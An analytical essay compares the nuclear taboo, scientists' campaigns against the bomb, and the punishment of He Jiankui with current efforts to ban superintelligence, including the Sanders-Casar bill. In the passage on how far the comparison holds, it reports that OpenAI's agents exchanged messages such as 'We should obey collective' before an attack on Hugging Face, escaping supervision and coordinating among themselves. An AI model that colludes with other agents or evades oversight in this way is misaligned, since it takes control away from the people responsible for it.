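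This reply defends the rule against acquiring nuclear weapons, but not the exemption. Gusterson and Biswas are right that the exemption weakens the moral case, because it is hard to make people abhor a weapon while the most admired countries keep it. An unequal norm can therefore last for decades because countries find it in their interest, without ever producing the moral revulsion that Tannenwald describes.

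### Access to AI and the fear of a permanent hierarchy

Some plans for controlling AI would rely on a club of technologically advanced states. As Hatz reports, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that such a club could create or deepen divisions between countries, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chips would have created such divisions in law. It would have given 18 allies and partners almost unrestricted access, capped sales to most other countries and barred sales to China and some others. The 18 did not include India or any country in Africa or Latin America. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

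Governments outside the favoured group have mostly asked for more AI. Around fifty African governments backed a declaration in Kigali in April 2025 that proposed a $60 billion African AI fund. In July 2025 President Lula of Brazil said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries, and the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and better access to the technology for developing countries. At the summit India hosted in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for AI to be democratised, especially for poorer countries.

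China has presented itself as the champion of these demands. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China has an obvious interest in giving this warning, since American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, but Molotov also had an interest in condemning the American nuclear monopoly, which was real.

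Most of these complaints are about who controls AI and who gets to use it, not about restraint as such, and several of the same governments support limits. Brazil's Senate passed a bill regulating high-risk AI in December 2024. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Chinese government's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, which is meant to cover both safety and the gap in AI capacity. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States was one of two against.

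Support for such limits does not mean these governments would accept a ban on superintelligence. None of the documents from Kigali, Rio or New Delhi calls for one, and a government that needs better hospitals and schools may see little reason to use its influence on a danger that seems remote. Some would object to any restraint that made useful AI scarcer or more expensive. A limit on training like the one Scher and colleagues propose might do that, although it would also hold back the leading countries and let others catch up to the limit. It would therefore be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, provided poorer countries could get the chips and Washington and Beijing did not exempt themselves.

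Exempting one country would do more damage to a norm against superintelligence than exemptions did to the nuclear norm. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb and, after some decades, won acceptance. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting advantage, the others might never get that chance, so they would have much stronger reasons to refuse any rule that let one country go ahead. Equal terms would remove that objection, but India's absence from the treaty banning nuclear weapons suggests that they may not be enough for a country that already has the technology or expects to have it soon.

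## Scientists who campaign against their own technology, from the Franck Report to the Statement on Superintelligence

Some of the people building the atomic bomb were the first to campaign against its use, starting in the spring of 1945, before the first test. Many of the best-known campaigners against superintelligence also helped to create the technology they fear. Research by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, underlies today's AI models. Finnemore and Sikkink's term for such campaigners is norm entrepreneurs. These scientists have an unusual claim to attention because they understand the technology better than the officials they hope to persuade. The atomic scientists had no effect on the decision to use the bomb. Any influence they had came later, through the organisations they built after losing that argument.

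### The Franck Report

Scientists at the University of Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had worked quickly because they feared that Germany would build it first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The next month a committee of seven, chaired by James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate in physics, considered what the bomb would mean after the war.

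Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not stay safe by keeping the bomb to itself. Foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had uranium. A bigger arsenal would not help much either, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was crowded into a few cities. Only an international agreement could protect the country, and other governments would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

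The committee also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

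Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide to Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, added a cover note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also thought that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like, an early version of the claim that the taboo depended on Hiroshima. Compton then served with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on the scientific panel that saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June the committee that advised Truman on the bomb agreed. Neither group seriously considered the proposals for international control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

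The Franck committee was right about the arms race but probably too hopeful about preventing it, because it thought that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement. Stalin ordered his crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, which fits the committee's warning, but his spies had already told him about the American project, and Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. A demonstration in a desert would probably have started the race too, as the committee expected.

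### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, a member of the Franck committee, had done as much as anyone to start the bomb project. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Einstein, that urged the United States to begin work. By the spring of 1945 he was trying to send Truman a memorandum against using the bomb, but James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, refused to pass it on.

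Szilard then wrote a petition. Early drafts opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use it against Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had rejected them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed it in Chicago on 17 July, the day after the first test. The Franck Report had relied mostly on strategy, but the petition made a moral argument. It said that America's lead carried "the obligation of restraint", and that the first country to use the bomb might be responsible for "opening the door to an era of devastation". In a covering letter of 4 July, Szilard told colleagues that people were condemning ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that scientists who kept quiet about the bomb would have less excuse.

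Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to the petition. At Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, many people were willing to sign until the military stopped the petition as a security risk. Edward Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. General Groves held the Chicago petition until August, when Stimson's assistant marked it secret and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

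The signers had little protection. Few of them worked on weapons after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they did not want to. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when each had left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Szilard's campaign may also have deepened the military's distrust of scientists, which contributed to the loyalty investigations of the 1950s.

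The scientists did better once they could speak in public. Members of the Franck committee helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, edited the magazine until he died in 1973. He published a censored version of the report there in May 1946. It could no longer affect the war, but it gave Americans an argument from insiders that using the bomb had been a choice.

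### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

The hydrogen bomb brought scientists back into the argument. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril", then looked for eminent scientists to support its message. Einstein agreed shortly before his death. The resulting *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Its eleven signers included the American chemist Linus Pauling, the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa and the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

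The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. It did not ask for a taboo on nuclear weapons. The signers welcomed an agreement to renounce the weapons, but only as a first step, because they thought it an illusion that people could keep war and give up the bomb. They expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as fighting began. So far, events have contradicted them. Nuclear states have fought many wars since 1955 without using the bomb, though never an all-out war with one another.

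In 1957 the manifesto led to a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences that followed were private, and participants were supposed to speak for themselves, not for their governments. In practice Soviet and Chinese delegates were under political control, and some Americans kept in close touch with the White House. A US Senate subcommittee investigated Pugwash in 1961, and critics called it a communist front.

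Pugwash's best-documented influence is on missile defence. Soviet scientists at first saw nothing wrong with shooting down incoming missiles. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes how American colleagues worked to persuade them that such defences should be limited, because each side had to remain able to retaliate. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. It is less clear whether the treaty needed Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if the talks had any effect, they made Soviet negotiators willing to propose broad limits, but that the two sides might have reached the same treaty without them. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft,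 Nehring and Sachse, 2018) concludes that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have affected policy directly, though this is hard to assess because its meetings were private. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, a signer of the manifesto who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Stigma had little to do with this success. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates started from deterrence, while the Japanese, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, dissented. Pugwash could offer both governments a way to make the arms race safer while keeping their bombs. An AI equivalent would be private talks between American and Chinese researchers about how to inspect each other's laboratories. Such talks might be useful, but they would not make anyone ashamed of building superintelligence.

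### From the pause letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

AI researchers began issuing public warnings of this kind in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory paused, and Musk started an AI company, xAI, within months. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not ask anyone to stop doing anything, so the heads of the leading companies could sign it and continue developing AI.

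The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its introduction defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), covers AI that does so on "most" cognitive tasks.

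The early signers included Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Susan Rice from the Obama administration, Steve Bannon from Trump's first administration, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. One of the laureates was Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign group that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the treaty banning nuclear weapons. More than 50,000 people signed within weeks. The statement's page later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the group Ekō. Most of the signatures came in those first weeks, but politicians have since paid the statement more attention.

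The organisers say they want to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the race, so that each opponent knows the others exist and knows that they know it too. This is a sensible aim for norm entrepreneurs, since people are more willing to condemn something when they expect others to join them. Groves prevented such common knowledge in 1945 by keeping scientists at different sites from learning what their colleagues thought.

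### The demand reaches Congress

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. The text, which his office published as *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Szilard could not get his petition to the president, but a Senate bill quoted the Statement five months after its publication.

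In July, staff at the leading laboratories issued an appeal of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch, and by 2 August Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory believes it can slow down alone.

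Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first criterion sets a much lower bar than the Statement on Superintelligence does, and it is doubtful whether officials could apply it.

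The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

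Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most probably end in an existential catastrophe. These employees took a greater risk than their executives because they supported a law that would forbid their employers' declared goal. Their position is closer to that of the Chicago petitioners, although, unlike the petitioners, they can speak publicly.

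Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far weaker rules, and President Trump opposes slowing AI development. If it does not pass before the next Congress convenes in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On the day they unveiled it, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, made the same demand of governments in general and urged them not to wait for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

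### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its statement. In the poll, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since a person can want AI regulated and still want the United States to win the race.

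The wording behind the 64% result also matters, because it describes superintelligence as something that scientists do not yet agree is safe. Few people would want to build a dangerous machine before finding out how to control it, so it is striking that a third of respondents did not choose this option. With this wording, the poll measures support for a safety condition, and is weaker evidence of whether people would accept the bill's permanent ban or its pause on other advanced AI.

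Americans may also support limits on AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Cappelletti cites a 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Opposition to data centres could win votes for a bill like Sanders's, as fear of fallout did for the test ban. But fallout came from the bomb tests that protesters wanted to stop, whereas a data centre that ran on clean power and paid its neighbours well could still train a superintelligence.

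### Objections to a ban

When the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that it did not explain how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Events partly support Alexander. Scher and colleagues say their draft agreement describes what the prohibition could look like in practice, and the Sanders-Casar bill is another attempt to work out the details. But Scher and colleagues would limit the computation used in training, while the bill would mostly limit what a system can do, so the signers may not agree on the rule they asked for.

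Stuart Russell calls the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". This is formally right, because the prohibition ends when its conditions are met. But a field as divided as AI might never reach the broad consensus the statement requires, and then that condition would work like a ban. The bill does not have this ambiguity, because it has no conditions for lifting the prohibition.

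The most common objection is that China could keep building while American laboratories stood still. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, told Casar that a mandatory pause should wait for an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address what China would do. Sanders responds more directly that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and he thinks the United States and China could do the same for AI. But Reagan gave up American missiles only after the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own, whereas the bill would stop American companies first and seek agreements abroad afterwards.

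Others accept the danger but want a milder remedy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but asked for "a more measured approach" and has called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a conservative opinion column in Townhall, argues for regulation and better security instead. A milder rule would be easier to pass, but a licensing rule would allow careful companies to build superintelligence, while a norm against it has to treat building it as wrong.

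### How far the comparison holds

The Franck committee wrote about a weapon that its colleagues tested five weeks later. Physicists argued over how to use it, but hardly anyone on the project doubted that it would be enormously destructive. AI scientists are warning about something that does not exist, and they disagree about how dangerous it would be. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the danger.

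The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is a closer match. It also warned about a catastrophe that had not happened, and admitted that none of the experts would call the worst results certain. But it added that experts' views did not seem to depend on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". In AI, by contrast, some of the most knowledgeable people are among the least worried.

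Agreement among experts might matter less than it seems. The Franck committee had the physics right and forecast the arms race almost to the year, but officials ignored it because they were trying to end a war. The public began to listen in the 1950s, when scientists could point to radioactive dust on Japanese fishermen and strontium-90 in milk. The campaigners of 2026 have started to use similar evidence. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face, including "We should obey collective" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The messages show agents escaping supervision, which is an example of what the scientists fear, but they don't prove that a superintelligence would do the same on a scale that nobody could stop.

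Some AI campaigners also have a commercial interest in the technology they warn about. By 1945 Szilard wanted the government to hold back a weapon whose use would bring him no profit, whereas several signatories of the extinction statement or "Pacing the Frontier" run companies that are trying to build the most powerful AI in the world. Their warnings carry weight because they go against that interest, but listeners can reasonably ask why people who believe the warnings are still building. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him. Szilard's generation had accepted the same reasoning about Germany, but Germany's defeat removed their reason to build, and some of them then tried to stop.

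## He Jiankui and the punishment of a scientist who broke a norm

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. Fellow scientists around the world were the first to react, condemning him within days, and a year later a Chinese court sent him to prison. His case shows how people punish a breach of a norm, which the nuclear taboo can't show because it hasn't been broken.

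### The experiment and the rule against it

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) explains that the clinic could remove the virus from sperm before fertilisation, so the children were in little danger of catching it from their fathers. He wanted to protect them for life, so he used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. By his own account, the edit failed to reach both copies of the gene in one of the twin girls, who would therefore not be protected. The girls could also pass any changes to their own children.

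Scientists already had a rule against this. Organisers of an international summit in Washington had declared it "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" for the use in question (National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015)). The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions, so the later history of the embryo rule gives some idea of how a conditional prohibition fares over time.

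The rule was vaguer in practice. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". He Jiankui later told a bioethicist that he had met all the criteria. China's 2003 guidelines on embryo research prohibited such trials, but Zou, Li and Tao (2025) point out in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the guidelines specified no criminal charge or sentence.

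He Jiankui knew that his colleagues objected to creating gene-edited people before the safety problems were solved. At a meeting in California in January 2017, he himself called it "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to create gene-edited people.

### The people who knew

The experiment was less secret than the phrase "rogue scientist" implies. Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the experiment was wrong. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned him that he was risking a child's health, but also wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". None of the people in Cohen's account made the plan public. The norm made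 them disapprove, but it apparently wasn't strong enough to make them report a colleague.

Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, exposed the experiment after finding it in a Chinese registry of clinical trials, where He Jiankui had posted a description without telling his publicist. The story appeared on 26 November, the day before a second summit on gene editing was due to open in Hong Kong. He Jiankui had meant to announce the births himself once a journal had published his paper. A scientist who wants fame for breaking a rule has to reveal the breach eventually, but an AI company has less need to because it can profit from a model while keeping its training methods secret.

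### What the punishment consisted of

| Date | Sanction | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2018 | More than 100 Chinese scientists sign a statement calling the research "crazy" | Peers |
| 28 November 2018 | The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemn the experiment | Peers |
| 29 November 2018 | Chinese authorities suspend his research | State |
| 21 January 2019 | His university, SUSTech, dismisses him | Employer, a public university |
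| 30 December 2019 | A Shenzhen court sentences him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000 | State |
| 2020 | China adds rules on embryo research to its Civil Code and makes implanting edited embryos a crime | State |

Early press reports praised the births as a scientific advance, according to *He Jiankui* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Condemnation from He's peers ended the praise almost at once. David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the Hong Kong summit, rebuked him after his talk, and the organisers' statement called the procedure irresponsible and contrary to international norms (National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018)). His peers could condemn him so quickly because the 2015 statement had already defined the offence.

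Only the state could imprison He Jiankui. Investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had recruited eight couples with forged ethics papers and had other people take their blood tests, according to *Making sense of it all*. No statute then made editing a baby a crime, so the court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one colleague received two years and the other a suspended sentence of eighteen months.

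The legislature later closed the gap by amending the Criminal Law, and implanting an edited embryo can now bring up to seven years in prison. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* dates the amended law to 1 March 2021. The government had a reason of its own to be severe, because many foreign scientists already thought its rules too lenient. A government that regarded the experiment as a national achievement might have paid less attention to the summit.

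### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019 Eric Lander, then president of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and 17 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. According to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019), governments would pledge to allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to go ahead would have to give public notice, join an international discussion of whether the use was justified, and make sure its own people broadly supported it. Laboratory research and treatments that do not affect descendants could continue. The pledges would be voluntary, but Lander said, "You can enforce by international opprobrium."

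Some of the objectors agreed with Lander that the experiment was wrong. Baltimore called a ban "draconian" and contrary to the aims of science, although he accepted that editing babies was not yet safe or medically justified. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, said that national laws already amounted to a global ban, and feared that the word "moratorium" would discourage research funding. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought a thorough investigation and proper punishment would deter people better than a moratorium. Alta Charo, the bioethicist who had questioned He Jiankui in Hong Kong, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped him.

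Charo is probably right about that, given the forged papers. But a moratorium is also meant for people like the sixty who knew. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, argues that scientific leaders helped bring about the experiment by not drawing a clear enough line. Under a flat prohibition, a colleague who heard of the plan would have had less reason to treat it as a matter of private judgement.

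Governments never adopted the moratorium as Lander's group proposed it, but national rules had much the same effect. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had clear policies against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none allowed it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, did not get approval and has not gone ahead.

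However, the International Society for Stem Cell Research softened its wording in 2021, moving heritable genome editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". Even the 2018 statement condemning He Jiankui said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Scientists never agreed that editing a baby was wrong in itself, and they mostly objected that he had done it too early, in secret and without medical need.

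### After prison

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and began promoting gene therapies for rare diseases. In February 2023 he announced that he had a visa for Hong Kong, and officials there revoked it within hours, Taipei Times (2023) reported. *The outcast gene-editor* (Higgins, 2026) reports that he has since lived openly in a government-backed research hub north of Beijing. He now proposes to edit embryos against Alzheimer's disease. According to *He Went To Prison for Gene-Editing Babies*, Slashdot's summary of a WIRED interview, he says he has raised $7 million from private donors and plans trials in South Africa. He also told WIRED that he has a laboratory in Beijing, but in another interview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he admitted that he had none and said the government had taken his passport. He still speaks publicly about his work, but there is no public evidence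 that he has edited another embryo for a pregnancy.

Several American companies have taken up He Jiankui's goal. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur once married to him, launched the first to announce that it would try to edit embryos for births. She named it Manhattan Project, telling NPR (2025) that its mission was as significant as the original's and that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Eighty years after the Chicago petition, a company could advertise itself with the name of the bomb project. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and that Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which is testing its method on cells in New York.

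Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes two more companies. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be safe. Bootstrap Bio asks on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". In June 2026, scientists at Columbia University reported editing embryos with a more precise method, though not to start a pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American, in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics.

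None of these companies has announced a birth. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one in the United States. Some in the industry hope to get the clause repealed, and others have talked about working abroad. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal restrictions, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The Broad Institute's written patent licences for CRISPR tools also forbid companies to use the tools to alter human embryos for reproduction.

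The stigma on He Jiankui has lasted better than the stigma on his goal. A columnist whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reposted found that most scientists who privately favour embryo editing are still too timid to say so in public. Entrepreneurs are not afraid to say so, and they distinguish themselves from He Jiankui by promising openness and better science. A norm that condemns how someone did something is vulnerable because the next person can offer to do it properly.

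Undark also found unexpected support for embryo editing among people who fear superintelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a group that promotes the technology, thinks AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and hopes that more intelligent children could help prevent this. He sees AI as the greater danger, and therefore as a reason to relax the norm against editing embryos.

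### Could AI researchers punish one of their own?

The Chinese court could convict He Jiankui because he treated patients without the required licence, but training an AI model does not require a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists, can expel members who break its code of ethics, but nobody has to belong to it to work at an AI laboratory. SUSTech dismissed He and said it had known nothing about his experiment. A leading AI company would not enforce a norm against working towards superintelligence in this way, because researchers who do that work are doing what the company hired them to do, often for a great deal of money. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each to join its new Superintelligence Labs.

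Restraint also requires less sacrifice in genetics, which makes it easier for the profession to ostracise someone who breaks the norm. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit from editing because every embryo would otherwise inherit the disease.

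AI researchers have occasionally acted like the scientists in Hong Kong. In April 2018 more than fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha. KAIST's president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the organisers called off the boycott within days. KAIST depended on its foreign colleagues, and it gave up little by making the promise because it said it had not planned to develop such weapons.

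Researchers at xAI's competitors made a similar protest in 2025, with a more modest aim. When Elon Musk's company released its Grok 4 model that July without a report on its safety testing, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. They objected to the missing report, which a company can supply without slowing its AI development, and xAI published one in August.

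Individuals have mostly refused by resigning. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI in late 2024, said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI the next month over its agreement with the Pentagon, citing surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic that September alarmed the public more than the others did. None of these departures stopped the companies from developing new models.

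A resignation mainly harms the person who resigns. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, but the publicity changed only how the company treated departing staff. The employees who later endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence were asking the government to impose the kind of penalty that their profession cannot.

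Conferences have some power because researchers build careers on the papers they get accepted. In March 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected about 500 papers because an author of each, also serving as a reviewer, had used AI to review other people's work after agreeing not to. The organisers had a clear rule, a way to catch people breaking it, and something the offenders wanted. Conferences could in principle also refuse papers from laboratories that pursue superintelligence. But the rules they enforce now concern honesty and the treatment of research subjects, and the leading companies publish little about how they train their best models, so a ban on their papers would hurt them less than it would hurt a university.

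## Stigma against companies: nuclear weapons makers and AI laboratories

AI companies need investors, lenders, staff and customers, and campaigners can try to persuade any of these to stay away. If enough investors refuse to buy a company's shares, the price falls and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. Banks can also refuse to lend, and staff can refuse to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. But reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses since 2024.

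Campaigners have tried to make investors and banks shun the makers of cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and have had much more success with cluster munitions.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many smaller bombs. Some of these don't explode until someone steps on them years later. A 2008 convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), twelve members have also made it illegal to invest in companies that make them.

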